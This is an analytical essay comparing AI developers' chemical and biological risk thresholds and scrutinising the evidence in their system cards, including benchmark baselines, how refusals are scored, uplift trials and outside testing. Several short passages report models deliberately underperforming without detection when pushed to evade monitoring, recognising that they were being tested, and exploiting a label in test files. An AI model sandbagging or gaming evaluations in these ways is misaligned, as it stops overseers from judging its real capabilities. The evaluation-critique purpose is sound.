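| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or no human at all | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the full production of a regulated or novel threat | "enable", or "without human intervention" | – | Could be millions of deaths |
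| Google critical level | "low to medium resourced actors" | "reference scenarios" | "uplift" | No generative AI | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Google tracked level | The same actors | The same scenarios | "uplift" that creates a "material risk" | No generative AI | "significant but not severe harm" |
| Meta | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Complex chemical and biological work | Enough to "succeed" or "consistently execute" | Public research and tools | A catastrophic outcome |
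| Microsoft Medium | An expert with a doctorate | Developing a known threat | "some assistance" | – | – |
| Microsoft High | An expert, or someone with a science education | Novel threats for the expert, known ones for the other | "meaningful uplift" | – | – |
| Microsoft Critical | An expert, or a low-skilled actor | Highly dangerous novel threats for the expert, known ones for the other | "meaningful uplift", or "significantly lowers the barriers" | – | – |
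| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | Producing and deploying a weapon | "material uplift", enough to do it "reliably" | Public research and tools | – |
| xAI | Anyone who asks | Restricted biology and chemistry questions | 1 answer in 20 | – | – |

### Who gets help, and with what

Many more people have a science degree than have the skills to make a biological weapon, so a model that gave them those skills would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Most companies therefore start with novices, but they define the term differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example. OpenAI specifies a "relevant" basic technical background, which might exclude a software engineer whom Anthropic would include. Amazon counts everyone who is not an expert in the subject, so a chemist with a doctorate could be a novice in biology under Amazon's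 wording but not under Anthropic's.

Google classifies people by their resources rather than their training, so a skilled biologist with little money falls within its critical level, while a rich group of amateurs may not. Google does not specify how much money or equipment "medium resourced" allows in either its framework or its glossary.

None of the thresholds in the table refers to a state weapons programme. The closest is CB-2, for which Anthropic envisages a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it is focusing on the kinds of team that actual attackers could realistically have. A state programme may also have specialists already, in which case the model would add less.

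The companies' thresholds tend to pair novices with known threats and experts with novel ones. OpenAI explains this best. A model at its High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". Novel threats are worse partly because society may have no defences ready for them. But the pairing leaves out trained people who want help with known threats. Of the thresholds in the table, only Microsoft's Medium level plainly covers them.

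Whether a threshold says "and" or "or" can matter as much as its choice of actor. In the 2025 wording that the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, Anthropic's lower threshold covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. The current text says "create/obtain and deploy". Read literally, the old threshold would cover a model that helped only with production, but the new one would not. Anthropic may well apply the two in the same way, though the threshold does not require it to.

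Chemical risk also gets less attention than biological risk under these thresholds. OpenAI says in a footnote that it will prioritise biological tests, because biological threats could do more damage, and will use the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could therefore stay below High without OpenAI closely examining its chemical capabilities.

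### How much help, and compared with what

These thresholds depend mostly on the words "significantly", "meaningfully" and "materially", which no company in the table quantifies. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must therefore use their own judgement about how much uplift is acceptable, and that this makes companies harder to compare.

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people with science degrees to attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. With the tools of 2021, 5 of them succeed. With everything publicly available today, including rival chatbots, 12 succeed. With the company's new model, 15 succeed. The company could describe this result in four ways:

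| Baseline | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | Success triples | Up 1 percentage point |
| Today's public tools | Success rises by a quarter | Up 0.3 percentage points |

All four descriptions are true. Without misreading its own framework, a cautious company could call the threefold increase obviously meaningful, and a company with a launch date could say that 985 of the 1,000 people still failed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High threshold for the same reason, since it is unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

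The baseline is easier to specify, and the choice has a large effect over time. If a company compares each model with what is already public, every new model may add only a little, even though the whole series has added a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and notes that a fixed year avoids it but may become too rigid as the world changes. This concern is fair for a baseline of 2021 tools, since a company cannot easily recruit people in 2026 who have learned nothing from AI.

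OpenAI's High threshold and both of Google's levels use fixed baselines, which are safer. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, which is nearly equivalent to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. CB-2's baseline is slightly weaker because it includes the best AI models of 2023. Amazon and Meta compare their models with what is currently public, so their thresholds become harder to cross as other companies release better models.

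Anthropic's CB-1 threshold no longer specifies a baseline for comparison or how much money and time an attacker is assumed to have. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum recorded that Anthropic compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. Anthropic could still test models that way, but its policy no longer commits it to doing so.

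Amazon and Meta also require reliability. Amazon's non-expert must be able to produce a weapon "reliably", and Meta's small groups must carry out some laboratory work "consistently". The Forum sees this as a way to account for practical obstacles, since someone can know a procedure without being able to carry it out. The requirement also makes the thresholds harder to reach. A model that gave an attacker a one-in-ten chance of success could be very dangerous if he could keep trying, even though he could not succeed reliably.

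### How bad the harm must be

OpenAI is the most precise about severity. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 5,000 people would count as severe for OpenAI but would fall far short of CB-2.

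It is less clear whether the same attack would count for CB-1. The CB-1 threshold refers to "catastrophic damages". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. If "catastrophic damages" means harm on that scale, the threshold for known weapons is very high. Anthropic seems more likely to mean something broader, but the policy doesn't make this clear.

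Google separates its two levels with the words "severe" and "significant" but defines neither. An earlier version of its threshold, which the Forum quotes, referred to a "mass casualty event". That was also vague, but it at least made clear that harm would be measured in lives. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

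The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" has a further ambiguity. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 10,000, the additional expected harm is

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 deaths a year.

This model has crossed the threshold if Google means the attack itself must be severe, but 100 deaths may not be enough if it means the expected harm must be severe. The second reading would let much more dangerous models stay below the critical level.

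### Capability, outcome and refusal

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A capability threshold describes what a model can do or help someone do. An outcome threshold describes how much a model would contribute to a harmful event. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable probability and severity of harm, and a compute threshold sets a limit on the processing power used in training. Risk thresholds most directly measure what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate probability and severity well. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

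Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are mainly about capability. Google's critical level mixes capability with risk, since it requires uplift and also expected harm.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework sorts models into three tiers by the outcomes they could enable, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta may release a model that gives no significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario. It will not release one that gives significant uplift but cannot "uniquely enable" the scenario, and it will stop developing one that can uniquely enable a complete scenario. An advantage of this approach is that every tier refers to an actual harm. But if two companies reach the same capability in the same month, each could argue that its model does not uniquely enable the scenario, and neither model would be in the top tier.

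xAI uses a measured refusal rate. It aims to keep its model's answers to restricted questions below 1 in 20, on an internal set of questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This is the only threshold in the table with a number attached to the model's behaviour, and it comes closest to the UK government's standard that different people with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold.

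Unlike the others, xAI's test measures how often a model refuses. A model that could guide a novice through the whole process would therefore pass if it refused often enough, and a weak model that answers every question would fail. OpenAI measures capability with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. That capability matters if someone steals the weights, because a thief can retrain the model not to refuse.

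The figure of 1 in 20 may also understate the chance that a persistent user gets an answer. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of being answered, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real refusals are not independent, and a model may refuse the worst questions every time. Still, xAI's threshold is based on the average user, and a persistent user matters more. The Future of Life Institute adds that xAI did not link the figure to any particular threat or safeguard.

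### Anthropic's revision of May 2026

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on May 26, 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy, saying the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern" (a threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how). On the page that lists each version, Anthropic does not say whether the change made the threshold easier or harder to cross, but it links to a redline against version 3.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change.

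The 2025 version, which Anthropic called CBRN-4, helps show how the threshold has developed over a longer period. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, before version 3.3, so version 3.3 did not directly replace the 2025 wording.

| Part | CBRN-4, 2025 | CB-2, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
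| With what | Developing CBRN weapons, for example through novel designs, faster processes or lower technical barriers | Novel chemical and biological weapons, from design to deployment |
| How much | "substantially uplift" | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds |
| Baseline | – | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | – | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

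Between 2025 and May 2026 the threshold rose in most respects. A model that halved the time a state programme needed to produce a known weapon would probably have crossed the 2025 threshold, because "substantially accelerating existing processes" was one of the examples. It would not cross CB-2, which requires a novel weapon. A model that helped with most of the work but left one essential step to a human specialist could also stay below CB-2, because CB-2 requires that the team be able to get from design to deployment.

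The threshold became lower in one respect, because CB-2 covers private teams without state support, which start with fewer resources. However, a model that could replace a world-leading specialist for a private team would probably also greatly help many state programmes, so few additional models may meet the threshold as a result of this change.

The redline should show how much of this changed in May and how much in February. A reader who finds that a model stayed below CB-2 after May should check whether it would also have stayed below the threshold as worded in version 3.2. Anthropic still deserves some credit for making the threshold much more specific. "Substantially uplift" is very vague, whereas an outside expert could at least form an opinion on whether a team of recent PhDs still needed to recruit one of a few hundred people.

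### A model that helps biologists but not novices

The differences are clearest when every threshold is applied to the same model. Suppose a model makes trained biologists much more effective but doesn't help anyone with less training. In one case, it helps the biologists only with known threats. In the other, it also enables them to develop a highly dangerous novel threat that they could not have developed alone.

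| Threshold | Helps with known threats only | Also enables a novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | No | No |
| Anthropic CB-2 | No | Only if it replaces a world-leading specialist from design to deployment, for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI High | No | No |
| OpenAI Critical | No | Yes |
| Google critical level | Possibly | Probably |
| Google tracked level | Possibly | Probably |
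| Meta | Not in the low- and moderate-skill scenarios | Possibly |
| Microsoft | Yes, at Medium | Yes, at High or Critical |
| Amazon | No | No |
| xAI | Depends on how often it refuses | Depends on how often it refuses |

In the first case, neither Anthropic's two thresholds nor OpenAI's two apply, however much the model helps. Google's might apply, because a biologist with a modest budget is a "low to medium resourced" actor, but that depends on the reference scenarios, which Google's framework does not describe, and on how much additional harm Google expects. Only Microsoft's Medium level clearly covers the model, and "some assistance" is enough to reach it.

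In the second case, OpenAI's Critical threshold and its halt rule apply. The model doesn't meet the High threshold because it doesn't help novices. Whether Anthropic's threshold applies depends on how complete the help is. The entry for Meta is uncertain because the Frontier Model Forum left several of Meta's scenarios out of its list, although it names Meta among the companies that consider help for highly skilled actors. In a similar example, the Forum says that a model that makes a trained biologist more efficient may cross a critical threshold if it makes a dangerous new pathogen easier to create.

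The companies have a reasonable argument for leaving out the first case. Trained biologists are few compared with novices, and many of them need little help with known threats, so a model may change less for them. But someone who can already do most of the steps may need only a little help to complete the rest. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists help for highly skilled actors among its concerns about misuse, even though the company's High threshold covers only novices.

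A model that crosses no threshold may still have safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had already put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, a model below High. Google DeepMind also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, though both companies are describing their practice rather than committing to it.

The choice of actor also affects testing. A company whose threshold concerns novices has good reason to recruit novices for its trials, but a trial without biologists cannot measure how much a model helps biologists.

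### Whether vague thresholds are justified

The better argument for loose wording is that the science is young. The Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear what combination of evidence would show that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI admits that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. A company that tied its threshold to a particular test could be bound by a bad one. Anthropic gave this reason when it removed predefined tests from its policy in 2024. It said that such tests might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

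Precise tests also encourage gaming, because a company that knows which questions it will be judged on can train its model to refuse them without making the model much safer in general.

The other argument is that a full list of the steps at which a model must not help would be an information hazard, because attackers could learn from it which steps are hard. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta withholds the details of its threat scenarios for this kind of reason. Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", but that it kept a list of worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute and the Forum.

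These arguments justify some of the companies' vagueness, but not all of it. The dangerous details are those about methods and obstacles. A company could state what share of novices must succeed, which year it uses as a baseline and how many deaths count as severe without telling an attacker anything useful. OpenAI already publishes a baseline year and a number of deaths, and Anthropic describes the kind of team it has in mind and says roughly how many specialists the model would have to replace.

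Even when the science is uncertain, companies should publish a numerical threshold, call it provisional, and revise it openly. For example, a company could say it will treat a model as having reached the threshold if, in the company's best trial so far, the model at least doubles the success rate of people with a science degree. The figure might be wrong, but outsiders could debate it and would notice if the company changed it shortly before a launch.

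Vague wording also does the most damage when a model is close to the threshold, because the company must then decide what "meaningful" means when it may already have spent a great deal of money on the model. Much of OpenAI's framework dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The planned rewrite would be a natural place to define "meaningful" numerically.

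## Checking the evidence published with each model

A threshold such as OpenAI's High level describes what someone could do in a laboratory with a model's help. Nobody can test that directly, because the experiment would mean making a weapon, so companies collect indirect evidence. They ask the model sets of questions, have experts try to get dangerous help from it, run trials comparing people with and without the model, and let outside organisations test it. Staff then weigh the results and decide that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that they cannot rule it out.

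The most realistic evidence takes the longest to collect, so developers tend to base the conclusion in a system card mainly on question sets, which are much less like the situation the threshold describes.

### Question sets and expert baselines

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good example because it gives the number of questions, the experts and the scores. OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than reading, so its four tests for the High threshold concern things that go wrong in a laboratory. For each test, OpenAI sets a warning level based on how well human experts did.

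| Test | Questions | Experts | Warning level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, from SecureBio | 322 | 36, averaging 22.1% | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, written with Gryphon Scientific | 60 | Their most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

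With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High.

Three of the warning levels are roughly the score that only one expert in five beat. In a group of 12, that score depends on the best two or three people, so another 12 experts might have produced a noticeably different level. This hardly matters for the virology test, because Astra scored two and a half times the experts' average. The experts were also answering questions within their own specialities, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

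The number of questions matters too. If the 108 questions about published procedures are a random sample of such problems, the margin of error on Astra's adjusted score is

1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) ≈ 9 percentage points.

The true score could then be as high as 54 or 55%, about the experts' level, so even the one test Astra failed does not clearly show that it performs worse than they do.

#### How refusals change a score

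A model may refuse a question it could have answered, and companies score refusals differently. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as wrong, 75% if they are left out, and 80% if they count as correct. OpenAI reports scores calculated the first and last ways, and treats the last as an upper bound on what the model can do. SecureBio leaves refusals out, so the difference between the 57.8% it gave Astra on its virology test and OpenAI's 63.1% is not evidence that SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about the model.

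On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which was below the warning level of 48. Counting refusals as correct raised its score to 54, above the warning level.

OpenAI later released a model that makes it possible to check this adjustment. GPT-Rosalind-6, which is for approved biology organisations, has the same weights as Astra but refuses less, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On the same test, it refused 9.4% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Astra. It answered 47 questions correctly, or 51 if refusals are counted as correct. Astra's refusals therefore hid a good deal of its ability, but OpenAI's adjustment somewhat overstated how much.

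Refusals can also make a newer model look less capable than it is. SecureBio notes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards. Anyone comparing two models needs to know how often each refused, and whether both had the same tools. Infobae reports that on October 30 OpenAI lowered one of Astra's scores in a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search and the models in the comparison had not. The correction was small, but it came eight weeks after the launch, so it is worth checking a card's change log before quoting a figure.

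High scores are also limited evidence. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning that models now do so well that their scores barely differ. And even if a model can answer a specialist's question perfectly, a novice may not know to ask it.

### Showing that a model is below a threshold

Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not elicit the model's best performance. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound for this reason. For its most sensitive tests, it also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse requests.

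OpenAI used four tasks to decide whether Astra had reached Critical in biology. In each, the model predicts the results of experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra did not reach the warning level on any of them. Its best scores on the first three were 0.53 against a warning level of 0.60, 0.40 against 0.60, and 0.45 against 0.75. On the fourth, where lower is better, it scored 12.58 against 9.40.

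These levels have a weaker basis than the ones for High. OpenAI set three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls all four preliminary. Nobody has shown that a model scoring 0.60 could help an expert create a new threat, or that one scoring 0.53 could not. OpenAI also changed its tests for this model, retiring two and introducing three. Astra scored below the old levels as well, and OpenAI published those results, so the change gives little reason for suspicion.

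One of the retired tests shows how a flaw can affect a score. In each problem, the model was supposed to choose from five candidates without being told that only one was right. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test files. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, which outsiders usually cannot do.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, according to the card's summary, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neither finding shows that a model held back on a biology test, but a "not reached" verdict is more convincing if the company has checked for deliberate underperformance and reports what it found.

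OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, adds several exploratory tests. Turner (2026) describes them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one test, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. With so few results, the test could detect only a very large difference between models. In another, by Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further instructions. This is close to the part of the Critical threshold that concerns models that can do the whole job without a person. However, OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning, so no score on this test could currently change the verdict.

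### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this method lets them follow up on promising answers and recognise dangerous ideas that nobody thought to write a question about.

OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. They gave it short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with little knowledge might when looking for ideas. According to the passage Turner quotes, the experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

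That is a good reason to withhold the ideas, but readers need to know how long the experts spent, how many attempts they made and how they judged the answers, none of which would help an attacker. The exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the model compares with a search engine or a textbook. Because the experts imitated a novice, the exercise did not measure how much the model would help a specialist who already has a plan.

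Governments also do some of the testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists red-teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as well as the company's own. Government testers may know more than a company can about what real attackers intend.

### Uplift trials on paper

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring what the thresholds describe, because it measures what people achieve with the model. The company assigns some people to use the model and others to work without it, then compares the two groups' results.

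In September 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans, and participants who had used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

Later models appear to help more. *Section 2*, a published summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The control group scored 27% on average, and people using the most capable setup scored 68%. Even so, a plan with four critical failures would probably not work.

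Planning trials don't test laboratory skills, and someone with an excellent plan may still contaminate every sample. Anthropic ran a trial of basic laboratory work in 2024 and saw no sign that Claude helped, but the trial had only eight participants, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people think, and as a reason to support a larger trial.

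### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, which would have made it difficult to favour a particular result.

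The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five harmless tasks modelled on stages of producing a virus. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to a group that had the internet without AI, while the other 77 also had the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

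The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse on this outcome.

| Measure | AI group | Internet group | AI rate divided by internet rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, as observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
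| All three core tasks, as estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical single task, as estimated from all the data | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The interval in the first row is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above that of the internet-only group.

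The researchers planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed, 18.8% of those with the internet and 40.4% of those with AI. At those rates, 153 people would have been enough. They calculate that, at the success rates they actually saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

#### What the 1.4-fold estimate means

After seeing the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues combined them in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The upper end happens to match the one for the main outcome, but the two ranges are for different quantities.

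The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all, which leaves about one chance in seven that it makes no difference or does harm, so uplift is not proven. But the interval includes 2, so the trial does not rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances of success, which many people would call meaningful uplift. A company could accurately quote the study as evidence that its model does little or as evidence that it helps. The estimate does make a very large effect unlikely. If these models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the trial would probably have shown it.

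Other results point towards a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

#### Why the result ages quickly

The trial tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. If the system card for a 2026 model cites the trial, that evidence is about much weaker models.

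How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. If they mainly lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not help much. But SecureBio and RAND researchers who read the participants' conversations found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a one-sentence summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models can correct that fault. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

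Another paper from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, complements the laboratory trial. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it asked whether novices with AI do better than novices with only the internet. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and his colleagues studied biology tasks that people do on a computer, which don't require manual laboratory skill. Comparing the two kinds of trial helps show what holds novices back. If AI helps them greatly at a computer but little in the laboratory, the remaining barrier is probably physical. If it helps in neither, the advice may be poor, or novices may not know how to use it. A computer-based trial alone cannot show that anyone could physically make anything, so even a large effect should not settle a verdict about a weapon.

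### Outside evaluators

Companies choose their own tests, so outside testing helps. SecureBio tested Astra before release, including a "helpful-only" version without biological safeguards. Its tests included tasks that OpenAI's four High tests do not cover, such as reproducing biological AI models from published papers. On six such tasks, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

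Outside testing can also lead a developer to change its model. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the separate classifiers switched off, one early version rarely refused a set of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers might never have noticed that one of the two layers, the model's own refusals, had been weak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes the model's biology results as mixed, without a distinct jump over earlier models.

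SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Eighteen days is enough to run benchmarks but far too short for a laboratory trial. SecureBio has also pointed out that access varies between developers, that companies often decide what outsiders may test, and that nothing requires the companies to act on the results. A card that mentions outside testing should therefore state which version the testers had, how long they had it, and who chose the tests.

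Cards also describe a model at a single point in time. SecureBio now regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, to see whether the models' refusals change after launch. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers the first month. Most models hardly changed, but one of Anthropic's went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Biologists probably welcomed the change, but earlier figures no longer described the model they were using.

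### How the companies' cards compare

The table lists verdicts from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the point in each that most needs checking.

| Model | Verdict | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out significant help to people with basic training | Whether later trials settled the doubt |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | Which wording of CB-2 applied |
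| Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | Limited uplift for people who lack the ability, uncertain for those with expertise | How much it helps trained biologists |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No more capable overall than Fable 5 | Whether that holds for biology in particular |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High as a precaution, not Critical | How OpenAI set the levels for Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High | How the two experts tested it |

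In its verdict on Sonnet 5, Anthropic is unusually open about a gap in its thresholds. It considers the model's uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise. Neither threshold covers trained people who want help with known weapons, so Anthropic could be quite wrong about how much the model helps them without having to change its verdict.

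Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with one the company had already assessed. This saves work and is often sensible, but the comparison needs biology scores to support it, because a model can be better at biology without being better overall. The company also cannot rely on the earlier assessment indefinitely, so a later model such as Claude Opus 5.5 needs its own evidence.

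The cards also give chemistry little attention. According to its contents list, the Opus 4.5 card covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks together on a single page, while the biology results and methods take up about twelve.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers the right topics, but for each test readers also need the score, the human baseline and the result that would have changed the verdict. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi previously criticized Google for describing tests but withholding the results when it released Gemini 3 Pro, although he found several similar omissions in Anthropic's 150-page card.

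Meta and xAI need different evidence because their thresholds work differently. Meta's top tier depends on whether a model can "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so Meta has to compare its model with models already public. It can't determine whether a model meets that threshold just from a score above the experts' average.

xAI aims to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, so its card should state how many questions it asked and whether testers reworded them after a refusal. The number matters more than it may seem. If a model answered 5 questions out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

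### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes testing Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with question sets, a planning trial and expert red-teaming. The results had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give significant help to people with basic scientific training. The company did not claim to have shown that the model gave such help, but it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar decision when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

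There is a good case for deciding this way, because proving uplift would take a large trial, and even a large one can be inconclusive, as the trial of 153 novices was. A company that waited for proof would meanwhile leave the model without stronger safeguards. If a mistaken precaution means the model refuses some biologists' questions, while a mistaken launch could contribute to a pandemic, the company should accept many false alarms.

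But a reader can learn very little from the phrase about how large the danger is, because it can describe either a model that has only just become hard to assess or one that would give a novice a great deal of help. It can also stay in use indefinitely. In September 2026, more than a year after it first took this approach, OpenAI was still treating Astra as High on a "precautionary" basis, though the model's virology score was by then far above the experts'. OpenAI said that more laboratory studies might yet change the conclusion.

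A company can make the verdict more informative by adding its best estimate. For example, it could say it sees a 30% chance that the model doubles a novice's chances of success, and describe the study that would change its mind. The number would be rough, but readers could compare it with the next model's.

### Why Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. In the card for both, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors but had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It called this a "much less clear judgment".

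The two findings are consistent. A model meets CB-2 only if it can replace a world-leading specialist from design to deployment, and a model could save a good team months of work without being able to do that.

The published results for the earlier Mythos Preview suggest that such a split can arise because specialist ability at one step isn't enough to complete the whole process. *Section 2* reports that the model scored better than three quarters of leading US specialists on one protein design task and nearly matched the best. Yet the people who used it to write plans still made several critical errors each.

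However, Anthropic put the current wording of CB-2 into effect on May 26, two weeks before the card, when it was very probably already testing the model. The 2025 version required only substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams, and a finding of significant help to well-resourced actors comes much closer to meeting that threshold. Anthropic says it changed the wording to better reflect the threat. That may be sincere, but it would be easier to accept if the company also published its verdict under the previous wording.

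Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently from in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold and so acted as though it had. It was again unsure about Mythos 5, but acted as though that model had not reached it. One defence is that a threshold for the very worst cases loses its purpose if any doubt is enough to cross it. Another is that broader safeguards would hinder legitimate research more often.

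Anthropic's plan for models that cross CB-2 calls for wider protections and more study, not a delay. This weakens the defence, because Anthropic could have taken those steps without withdrawing the model. The case for a second precautionary verdict was therefore fairly strong.

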